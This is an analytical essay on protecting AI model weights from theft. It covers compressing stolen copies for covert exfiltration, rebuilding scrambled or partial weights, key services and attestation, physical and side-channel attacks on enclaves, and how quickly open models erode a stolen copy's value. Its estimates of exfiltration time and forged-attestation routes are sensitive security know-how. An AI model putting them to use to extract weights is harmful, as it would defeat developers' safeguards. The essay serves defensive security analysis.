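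The models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI show how quickly this practice spread. Its Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, and the programmer Simon Willison's post *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) gives the download size as 959 GB, or about 8 bits per parameter. The software company Red Hat claims that its 4-bit version, *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), takes up about 75% less disk space. That is the saving from 16 bits, and compared with the 959 GB download it would be closer to half. Four months after Kimi K2, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) describes as a native 4-bit model.

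Moonshot AI's current model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3*, quantization-aware training began with fine-tuning, the training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take 5.6 TB, but the published weights take 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The published weights are 4-bit, though Moonshot may have kept more precise ones from training.

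Other developers also store weights at low precision. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with most of its weights at 4 bits and the rest at 8. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) reports that the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in about 160 GB, which works out to about 4.5 bits each. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google trains versions of its open Gemma 4 models for 4-bit storage, and for phones it mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights.

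Kimi K3's results suggest that a model with 4-bit weights can still perform close to the frontier. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 93.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, K3 scored 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Moonshot compiled these results from its own runs and public leaderboards, and it doesn't report 16-bit scores for K3.

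One might object that small losses on exam questions become large ones on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36%. This is a good reason not to treat a 95% score as 95% of the value. But K3 scored 42% on a test of very long programming tasks, against 35% for Fable 5 and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so training for low precision can evidently produce a model that handles long tasks well. (Fable 5 handed over 35% of those tasks to a fallback, which may have lowered its score.)

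Developers of closed models seldom say how many bits each weight has. RAND wrote in 2024 that companies commonly served models at half or a quarter of their full size. If that is still true, a cloud company and a business customer may well hold the same 4-bit file, in which case the customer's copy is not inferior.

### Compressing a copy in order to steal it

Ordinary quantization has to produce a model that runs well immediately. A thief can accept a copy that hardly works, as long as it is small enough to get out unnoticed and further training can restore it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how small such a copy could be.

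They compressed two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2-7B (7 billion), and then retrained the compressed versions on public data. The next table gives their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing earns 25%. The last column is for AQLM, a leading method of ordinary quantization.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Compressed, then retrained | AQLM |
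|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5%) | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5%) | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points after being compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text Alibaba originally used to train it. Random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy rather than the retraining.

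The larger 7B model did worse. It lost 5 points at 3 bits and 22 points at 1.5 bits, the latter about half of its lead over guessing, and the new method clearly beat AQLM only at the smallest size. Brown and colleagues gave this model a much smaller budget of 50 million tokens, which may explain the difference. If so, the outcome depends heavily on the thief's computing power. At the smaller model's proportion (1 billion tokens out of 7 trillion, or 0.014%), restoring a stolen GPT-4 would cost about $11,000, compared with the original $78 million. But nobody has restored a model of that size from such a small copy, and the 7B results suggest that the actual cost could be much higher.

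Brown and colleagues also suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might be compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They base this on the restored weights being numerically close to the originals. They lacked the resources to test whether the restored model could still answer questions. Closeness is also hard to compare across models, since the same proportional error looks smaller in a model whose weights are smaller numbers. The 160-fold figure is therefore a conjecture, unlike the 14-fold figure, which was measured on one small model.

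Brown and colleagues estimate how compression affects theft by a thief who controls a server remotely and has to send the weights out slowly among its normal traffic. The time needed is proportional to the size of the copy. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly what they assume for GPT-4, compressed 32-fold to half a bit per parameter. With the values they consider most favorable to the thief for the other factors, stealing the weights from a service that returns only text would take about 6,000 days at full size and 190 days compressed. If the service also returns images, it would take about 118 days at full size and just under 4 days compressed.

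How much compression helps the thief depends on how likely the defender is to detect the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. For the text-only service, compression would then raise the chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.2% to 83%. With images, it would rise only from 89% to over 99%, because the thief would probably have succeeded anyway. These figures assume compression to half a bit per parameter, which is lower than any level at which they tested capability on either model. With ordinary 4-bit quantization, whose losses are better known, the text-only theft would take 1,500 days and succeed about 22% of the time. The estimate leaves out the computing work of compressing the weights on the victim's server, which might itself raise an alarm.

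Compression is of little help to a thief with physical access to the machine. Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their analysis, since they could copy 2 TB onto a single portable drive. Heavy compression therefore matters mainly for holders whose likely thieves are remote, such as cloud companies with strict physical security, and less for customers whose own employees can open the server.

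Brown and colleagues tested three defences. They first retrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to make its weights harder to compress. The results were noisy, but compression became about 3–10% harder, which is tiny compared with a 14-fold reduction.

The second defence keeps changing the numbers in the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could largely undo the changes. They recovered the usefulness of one layer in tens of training steps by inserting it into a smaller working model. Recovering every layer at once was much harder. Adding random noise to the weights increased the attacker's errors by nearly 50%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and they expected a sophisticated attacker to filter the noise out.

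The third defence hides a 128-bit mark in a layer's weights that records when and where the copy was made. Computing the mark takes a tenth of a second. Brown and colleagues could still read it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not try to remove it deliberately, and heavy compression might damage it. The mark does not prevent theft, but if it survived, investigators could trace a stolen copy to its holder, and a negligence rule cannot work without that.

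### Copies with parts missing

A thief may also get only part of a model, because developers usually split large models into many files and a theft could stop halfway. Before 2025, research on stealing parts of a model concentrated on what an attacker could learn by sending queries. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) describes how Carlini and colleagues extracted one complete layer from commercial models this way. The result was important, but a single layer is far from a usable copy. More recent experiments have given the attacker most of the weights in disguised form and tested whether the attacker could rebuild the rest.

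These experiments come from work on phones and laptops, whose protected memory is too small and slow to run a whole language model. Some designs therefore keep only light calculations inside it. An ordinary chip does the heavy ones, using weights that the protected part has scrambled, and the protected part then corrects the results. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five published designs of this kind on four models, across ten combinations of model and task. The attackers had the scrambled weights, the public model the owner had started from, and up to 1% as much task data as the owner had used.

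| What the attacker started from | Average accuracy after training on the 1% of data |
|---|---|
| The complete, unprotected weights | 91.1% |
| The weights rebuilt from the five scrambled designs | 90.3–90.6% |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| The scrambled weights as they stood | 39.6–41.1% |

The scrambled weights alone were useless and performed worse than the public model. Rebuilding them worked because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that they still resembled the public model's. Zhou and colleagues then designed a stronger scheme. The same attack averaged only 62.2% against it, no better than the public model. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the new scheme, and they do not claim that the scheme would withstand an adapted attack.

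Earlier work had suggested the same. *MirageNet* (2026) describes attacks that produced near-identical clones when designs left most weights unprotected, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in designs that disguise data with noise prepared in advance. Several of the broken designs had appeared at leading security conferences, which is a reason to be wary of relying on partial protection.

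These results are limited evidence about frontier models. The largest model Zhou and colleagues attacked had 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were classifying sentences and images. More importantly, every attack needed a public starting model, and a closed frontier model usually has none. An open model from the same developer would be a poor substitute if the developer had trained the two separately. Data centres also have less need for designs that protect only part of a model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that running the whole model in protected hardware reduced throughput by only 4–7%, so it is practical for a cloud company to protect all the weights.

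A thief may not need every part of a model. Much of Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, consists of separate sub-networks, or experts, only a few of which work on any one token. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by an individual user, qtum, reports shrinking K3 to about 580 GB, under 2 bits per parameter, and then removing 64 of its 896 experts to reach 540 GB. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 1.92 to 1.96, a difference within the margin of error. These are one person's measurements, and predicting text is easier than the work people buy K3 for. The user could also choose which experts to remove, whereas a thief with an incomplete download would have only the experts that had been copied.

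*Kimi K2.5 P48 NVFP4 W4A4 Preview*, a trillion-parameter test release, combines 4-bit storage with a scheme that sets half of the expert weights to zero in a regular pattern. Its makers call the combination viable but warn that their benchmark numbers may change. This deliberate pruning doesn't show that a model would survive accidentally losing a few whole layers, because every token has to pass through them. A thief could try to train replacements. Brown and colleagues had difficulty recovering all layers at once, which suggests that replacing one missing layer might take little compute but replacing most of them would take a lot.

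A base model without its fine-tuning is another kind of partial copy. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the public model plus a little task data reached 62.5%, well short of the owner's 91.1%, so the missing fine-tuning protected the owner's specialised skill. How much it protects a frontier model depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues used public instruction data to help restore their small models, so a thief could probably teach a stolen base model to follow instructions fairly easily. The long additional training behind current reasoning models would be harder to copy. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking from Kimi K2 in this way and claimed record results for it, so a thief with only the older model would have lacked a substantial improvement.

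A developer gets much less protection in the reverse case, where a customer holds a fine-tuned variant. If fine-tuning leaves the weights close to the original's, anyone who steals the variant has most of what the developer trained. Narrow fine-tuning may make the model worse at other things, but the thief can continue training it.

### Which reduced copies count as usable

An 8-bit copy or a well-made 4-bit copy should count as a full copy. If the customer in the earlier example held a 4-bit version worth 95% of the original, the attacker's expected gain from targeting the customer would be 0.4 × 95 − 1 = 37, compared with 39 if the customer held the full model and 2 from targeting the cloud company. Even if the last few points of capability were worth half of the total value, the customer would still be by far the best target. A quantized copy of a Mistral model, known as Miqu, leaked in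 2024. Fine-tuned variants should also count as full copies unless someone has shown that the tuning destroyed the model's general abilities.

Whether a copy compressed to between about 1 and 3 bits per parameter is usable depends on who steals it. A professional hacker working alone would get a model that is bad at mathematics, and would probably lack the hardware to retrain one with a trillion parameters. A state agency might restore most of what was lost. A holder's copy can therefore be usable to RAND's OC4 and OC5 attackers but not to OC2 attackers. Usability also depends on the thief for a base model without its fine-tuning and, more tentatively, for a copy that lacks some of its experts.

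On present evidence, a few layers, or scrambled weights with no public model to compare them with, should not count as usable. A developer could in principle use this by giving two partners different halves of a model, neither of which works alone, so that a thief would have to steal from both. If the partners' yearly risks were 1% and 8% and independent, the chance of losing both halves in the same year would be 0.08%, lower than either partner's own risk. The partners would have to run the model together over a fast connection, which may be impractical for two companies. The protection would also weaken if either half were easy to approximate from a published model, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, or if the thief could steal the two halves in different years.

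## Experiments on encrypted copies

A thief can sometimes rebuild scrambled weights with the help of a public model, but cannot rebuild strongly encrypted ones. A partner that only stores an encrypted file is therefore hardly a weak point, but nobody can run the model in that form. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, explains that the arithmetic needs the actual weights. Methods of computing directly on encrypted numbers exist but are too immature for models of this size. Any holder that runs the model must therefore have a machine on which the weights appear in readable form.

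### From the stored file to the running model

The developer encrypts the weights before delivering them, and the holder keeps the encrypted file on ordinary disks. Only someone with the key can read it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic think the stored file needs less protection than the running model. But they warn that a thief can keep the file for years, until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

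In the invented example from the theory of target choice, the attacker's expected gain was 39 from a customer holding the full model and 2 from the cloud company. Suppose the customer instead holds only an encrypted file, and the attacker sees a 5% chance of ever getting the key. The file is then worth 5 instead of 100, and the expected gain from stealing it is 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1, so the attacker prefers the cloud company. Below a 2.5% chance, the expected gain is negative and the theft isn't worth attempting.

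Encrypting a partner's copy does not protect the copies the developer keeps. Models normally come out of training unencrypted, and a forgotten backup could be easier to steal than anything a partner has. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers either to destroy the unencrypted copies after making the encrypted ones or to run the last stages of training inside protected hardware.

To run the model, the holder's machine starts a program inside an enclave, as engineers call the protected memory of confidential computing. (They also use the term trusted execution environment, or TEE.) Even the operating system can't read this memory, and the enclave disables debugging tools, which could otherwise show an operator what the program is doing. At first it has the encrypted file but no key. The key is in a key service, a separate system that decides who may use it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's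 reference design, the enclave gets the key as follows:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software that it loads.
2. The enclave sends the key service an attestation document with these fingerprints and a new public key. The hardware signs the document with a secret key of its own.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software that the developer has approved.
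4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and returns it. Only that enclave can open the reply.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, and the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic, begin to answer requests.

Each step requires trusting someone. Anyone who has the secret key that signs attestation documents can vouch for a machine with no protection at all. Attestation also shows which program is running in the enclave, but not whether that program is trustworthy. The program handles readable weights, so whoever writes or builds it could make it leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the cloud company builds it, the developer cannot be sure that the company added nothing. They prefer that each party read the source code, build the program independently and check that the results are identical.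 The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, or an attacker could start one of them and receive the key to the weights.

Whoever controls the key service can also read the weights, so it matters where the service runs. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the company then "essentially has access to" the key and could decrypt the weights. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account at that cloud could also decrypt them by changing the rules on who may do so.

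A developer can avoid both dangers by running the key service on its own machines, but it must then build that service securely and connect it to the cloud over an outside network. The strictest arrangement puts the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This should be practical because a server keeps the weights in memory for a long time after loading them.

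If AWS ran both the key service and the machines for Bedrock, for example, encryption would protect the weights from outsiders and most AWS employees, but not from AWS as a company.

Once the model is running, the weights are in the accelerators' own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips restricts who may read this memory but leaves its contents unencrypted, because encrypting and decrypting at every access would be too slow. Someone who bypassed the access controls, through a flaw in the chip's built-in software or by attaching a probe, could read the weights directly.

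A frontier model also needs many accelerators that exchange data. Jain and colleagues report that NVIDIA's protection covers the links between accelerators inside one protected group, at most a full rack, but not the network between racks. One machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole cluster.

### What data centres do not yet offer as standard

In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), published alongside the white paper, Anthropic wrote that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. It added that the features for sharing encrypted memory between a server's main processor and its accelerators weren't yet well established. Until they were, Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers for the physical security of the data centre and for the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual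 ones.

Anthropic was therefore working on a compromise. A small trusted program, the loader, runs on a separate virtual machine, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators. The rest of the system can send it requests but cannot see inside it. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. If the loader runs correctly, an intruder elsewhere in Anthropic's system shouldn't be able to reach the weights, whatever else goes wrong.

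This helps a great deal against remote intruders and Anthropic's own staff, but much less against the cloud company, because the company's hypervisor separates the loader from everything else. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict which features would result, so the post is evidence of a plan in mid-2025, not of how Claude runs today.

Support for confidential computing also varies by chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post elsiejang1 wrote after November 2025, reported that Google's TPU accelerators did not yet support it. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's, each with a different security design. The post concluded that weights are "only as secure as the least secure chip or data center", which applies the weakest-holder claim to chips instead of companies. Even a careful cloud company may run the same model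 on both protected and unprotected hardware.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle to confidential computing. The *Confidential LLM Inference* tests showed only a small loss of throughput, and Jain and colleagues put the added delay at 10–20%. Neither seems large enough to deter a developer that worries about theft by a foreign state. Jain and colleagues nevertheless believe most models run without it, though they give no count.

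*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, makes a more optimistic argument. Private AI clouds process users' queries inside enclaves so that the operator cannot read them. If the weights are readable only inside the same enclaves, a thief would have to break the protections that guard the queries. The post calls this an important step towards SL5 and estimated a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private clouds by mid-2027.

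The argument is attractive because customers will pay for privacy, which gives cloud companies a commercial reason to build protections that also help secure the weights. But one flaw in the shared protection would expose both the customers' queries and the weights at every site that used it.

### Attacks on protected hardware

Several such flaws became public in 2025. Researchers showed that someone who can open a server can defeat the protections of current processors with cheap equipment. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the main memory.

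| Attack | Access | Cost of equipment | What the researchers exposed | Makers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Both call it out of scope |
| WireTap | Physical access | About $1,000 | Secrets in Intel's SGX enclaves, including attestation keys | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD-protected virtual machine | Both call it out of scope |

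The prices come from KU Leuven, which developed the attack, for Battering RAM, from The Hacker News (2025) for WireTap, and from Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) for *TEE.fail*. Earlier work had estimated the cost of watching a server's memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Even an OC1 attacker in RAND's scheme has $1,000, so cost no longer rules out any attacker in that scheme, though the attacks still require skill and time alone with the machine.

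The attacks exploit a design choice that favoured speed and memory size. Server processors encrypt main memory so that the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read it directly, but can recognise repeats and sometimes work out secrets from them. An older version of Intel's technology for personal computers varied the encryption at every write and resisted this kind of attack. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance, and waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel's change of method raised the maximum protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel told them that a software update could not fix the problem on current processors.

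None of these teams stole a frontier model. The interposers read main memory, but most of a running model's weights are in the accelerators' memory, so the stolen attestation keys are probably a greater danger than reading the weights off the wires. An attacker with one of these keys can make an ordinary machine look like a protected one, and a key service that accepted the signature would send that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

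Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of deception on working software. They obtained keys from an Intel machine listed as fully up to date, then ran unprotected programs, including an interface to a language model, while passing the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. SecurityWeek likewise reported that attackers could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without any enclave. The researchers could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

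If a developer's key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, an attacker doesn't have to open a partner's server. They can buy a machine, extract its key at home, and combine it with an encrypted file copied from any authorized holder, so the weakest point may be a computer that no authorized holder owns.

A developer can prevent this by accepting only chips it knows are in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues note that several blockchain services, which let strangers join with their own machines, are adopting lists of accepted machines or location checks. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control, and that anyone who relies on a machine should know how well its owner guards it. With such a list, the attacker again needs access to a listed machine.

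Processor makers say openly that their protections exclude physical attacks. Intel cites a 2021 publication in which it had already stated the limits of its memory encryption, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. It recommends a protective mode on newer processors that helps against Battering RAM. After the TEE.fail team extended the attack to newer machines, Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD declined to provide mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. It took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a response to a report by KU Leuven researchers and others.

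AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside its threat model, the set of attacks it promises to defend against. In December 2025 it released fixes for a flaw that also required physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while noting that its threat model did not oblige it to. It could fix this flaw because the weakness was in the processor's firmware, the software built into the chip, rather than in its memory encryption.

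The exclusions go beyond physical attacks to include side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory use. AMD called these out of scope in its *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, which concerns attacks by a malicious hypervisor, and again in its *TDXRay*, about a tool that traces which parts of memory an Intel-protected virtual machine uses. The cloud company controls the hypervisor, so its administrators are best placed to attack this way. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching patterns in encrypted data.

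*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Each chip derives the key that signs its attestation documents from this secret, so an attacker who has it can presumably forge them. Milan is an older generation, and the attacker would probably need high privileges on the machine, which a cloud administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host would have. Holders with these processors have less reason than they did in 2025 to assume that an attacker needs physical access.

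The makers' position is reasonable if the server is in a guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues agree that server enclaves are meant for such places and rely on the operator for physical security, but they object that many services use enclaves because they don't trust the operator. The same objection applies to closed models on customers' own premises, where the customer employs the guards and may be the one who wants the weights. KU Leuven researchers point out that even in a cloud company's building, maintenance staff could install a device, and the attack leaves no trace. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for enclaves with protection against physical attack, which Intel and AMD decline to promise.

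### Hiding the layout of the weights

If the weights are readable in the accelerator's memory, a developer can at least make them hard to reassemble. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to do this. Model-serving software usually places the weights in large continuous blocks, in the order the model uses them, so an attacker who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. To break up this order, CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across memory in 2 MB pieces, and fills the connection between the main processor and the accelerator with meaningless traffic.

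CloakLM hides the arrangement from people who see raw memory or traffic from outside the machine that runs the model, such as another customer of the same cloud, the owner of a different accelerator on the same network, or someone who has attached a device to the server. It hides nothing from an attacker who controls the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, because that attacker can look up where each piece is. Jain and colleagues exclude such attackers and describe their aim as imposing cost rather than keeping a secret.

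Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two earlier attacks. The first copies the accelerator's memory. In about eight hours, they rebuilt 11 GB of a model, or 16 of its layers, without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB with it. The second attack watches the traffic to the accelerator. They did not have the equipment for it, so they simulated it in software on a small image classifier. The simulated attacker's copy scored about 0.9 without protection and about 0.5, equivalent to guessing, when CloakLM had shuffled the layers.

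CloakLM caused little slowdown. It had no measurable effect on the time the models took to answer, and loading took about 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Scattering the pieces took between 1.6 and 3 seconds each time. Performance stayed stable when the software did this once every 1,500 steps, but doing it more often slowed the model down. The meaningless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes, a delay that would hinder only a thief with very little time.

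The 64 MB result is weak evidence of security because the simulated attacker only tried different orders of the pieces until one gave the right answers. At 2 MB each, 64 MB makes 32 pieces, which can go in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, so this was bound to fail. But each piece still contains about a million neighbouring 16-bit weights in plain form. A cleverer attacker might sort the pieces by their statistical properties, or match them against a published model or an older stolen version, much as Zhou and colleagues rebuilt scrambled weights from a public starting point. Jain and colleagues did not test an attacker who had adapted to CloakLM, and they expect that determined attackers may find ways around it. The tests also used at most two accelerators and models far smaller than frontier ones.

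CloakLM is therefore an inexpensive extra layer of protection, most useful where other users of a shared network are the main concern. It can also run on accelerators that lack confidential computing if someone adapts the software to them.

### Secure weight modules

A more ambitious proposal is the "secure weight module", which *AI Security Priorities* describes as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. For that agenda, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked the areas where progress would matter most for AI security. Implementing confidential computing came fourth, and developing a tamper-proof secure weight module came eighth.

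The idea resembles the hardware security modules that banks use for cryptographic keys. These modules sign or decrypt data on request but have no function for releasing the key, and they may erase themselves if someone opens the case. A secure weight module would presumably take in encrypted weights and user requests and output only the model's answers. An operator could own the device and still be unable to extract the model. The module would be designed to resist physical tampering, which enclave documentation excludes from its protections.

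No developer can rely on such a module yet, since the agenda lists it as something still to design and build. Its high rank there is evidence that experts consider the problem serious, but little evidence that a solution is near. The engineering looks hard. A cryptographic key takes up a few dozen bytes and fits in one small sealed chip, while a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and are spread over many accelerators that need power, cooling and frequent repair. A module that covered all the accelerators would have to keep out the same technicians who replace broken parts. A module that held only the key would be far easier to make, but it would leave the readable weights in ordinary accelerator memory.

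### Who each protection stops

Encryption can reduce the total risk even if it introduces a new point of failure. The five invented holders had a total yearly risk of 11.2%. Suppose encryption cuts the careless customer's risk from 8% to 1%, but makes every site depend on one key service and one kind of chip, which together have a 2% chance of failing in a way that exposes the weights. The total falls to 6.3%. The developer would be worse off only if the shared risk were above about 7%.

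The attackers each protection stops depend mostly on who has the keys and who has physical access to the machines. The table assumes the protections work as designed, except against the attacks described above.

| Attacker | Encrypted file, ordinary machine | Enclave, cloud company runs the key service | Enclave, developer runs the key service | CloakLM alone | Secure weight module (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
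| Remote intruder | Protects the file but not the running model | Stops most, unless they capture an account that controls the keys | Stops most, unless they break into the key service | Hinders one on a neighbouring machine, not one who controls the host | Should stop |
| Cloud administrator | Little protection | Depends on the company's internal rules | Stops ordinary access, but not every side channel or forged attestation | No protection if they control the host | Should stop |
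| Technician with physical access | Protects stolen disks only | No promise from Intel or AMD | No promise from Intel or AMD | Hinders known ways of copying memory | Should stop |
| Hardware maker | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection from the module's own maker |

The hardware maker's row is the worst, but an attacker there needs the most help. A maker could plant a flaw in its chips, and someone who stole its signing keys could certify a fake machine as genuine. Either would still have to steal the encrypted file or get it from a cooperating holder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list tampering by or at suppliers among the risks a developer inherits from its components. Few developers can do much about this beyond running their models on chips from several makers, which exposes them to the flaws in all of those chips.

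A developer can choose between the two enclave columns by deciding who runs the key service. If the cloud company runs it, the whole company, including anyone with the authority to change its internal rules, is a full holder of the weights, and the argument over whether its executives count as insiders matters. If the developer runs it, the cloud company's administrators lose the simplest route to the weights, but its technicians keep theirs.

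When a business customer's locked server depends on the developer's key service, the strength of the customer's passwords and the training of its office staff matter much less, because a remote intruder would mostly find encrypted data. The developer needs to know who can open the server, whether they can do so unobserved, and how quickly it would find out and stop sending keys.

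## Measurements of how fast an older copy loses value

A customer's copy of a model may be worth less to a thief than a cloud company's because it is older. How much less depends on what the thief wants it for. A company or a state may want a lead over its rivals, which an old copy provides only if it is still better than what the rivals can get elsewhere. A thief may also want help building other models, or help doing harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a weapon.

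### The lead over free models

A stolen model no longer gives its thief a lead once a better one is free to download. We can therefore estimate how long that lead lasts by measuring how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), of the research organisation Epoch AI, measured how far open models lag the frontier using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This test is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of random resamplings of the results. When Edwards and Emberson required a higher score, the lag rose to six months.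 The gap in scores averaged 8 points. Epoch estimates that the frontier gains about 14 to 15 points a year, so this gap equals six to seven months of progress, which is closer to the longer lag.

OpenAI's o3, the model that Los Alamos named as running on its supercomputer, scores 147.3 on Epoch's index. If someone had stolen a copy in April 2026, a year after its release, the copy would have been about 4 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.6), which came out that month and is free to download, and about 12 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), then the strongest closed model. Epoch's margins of error are wide (144.2 to 154.3 for o3, 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6), so o3 could be better than K2.6, but probably not by enough to justify a difficult theft.

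The lead had ended well before then. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking came within 1.5 points of o3 in July 2025, three months after o3's release, and an open model had passed o3 by January 2026 at the latest, when Kimi K2.5 scored higher. For a thief who wants only a lead, a copy of o3 has surely fallen below 7.5% of its full value, the level at which the attacker in the invented example gave up on the customer.

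Newer figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a copy stolen before release could keep its lead longer than these lags imply.

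Estimates of the lag for earlier years evidently depend on the method. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch's index later gave an average lag of only three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The lag could also grow again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that tighter controls on chips and new defences against copying may leave Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, up to nine months behind. Slowing the open models also keeps a stolen copy of a closed one valuable for longer.

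A commercial thief needs only a model that customers will pay for. The analyst firm RedMonk, as reported in @IT's Japanese news article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, thinks what matters is whether a model is good enough for practical work. It uses the closed models of November 2025 as a rough threshold and thinks open models reached it between April and July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. So if a year-old stolen copy is good enough to sell, a free model probably is too.

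Someone reselling an old model would also struggle to keep customers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) followed accounts on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Only about 5% of the accounts that tried a model were still active twelve weeks later, whether the model was open or closed. Many of the users were presumably only curious, so this is weak evidence about business customers.

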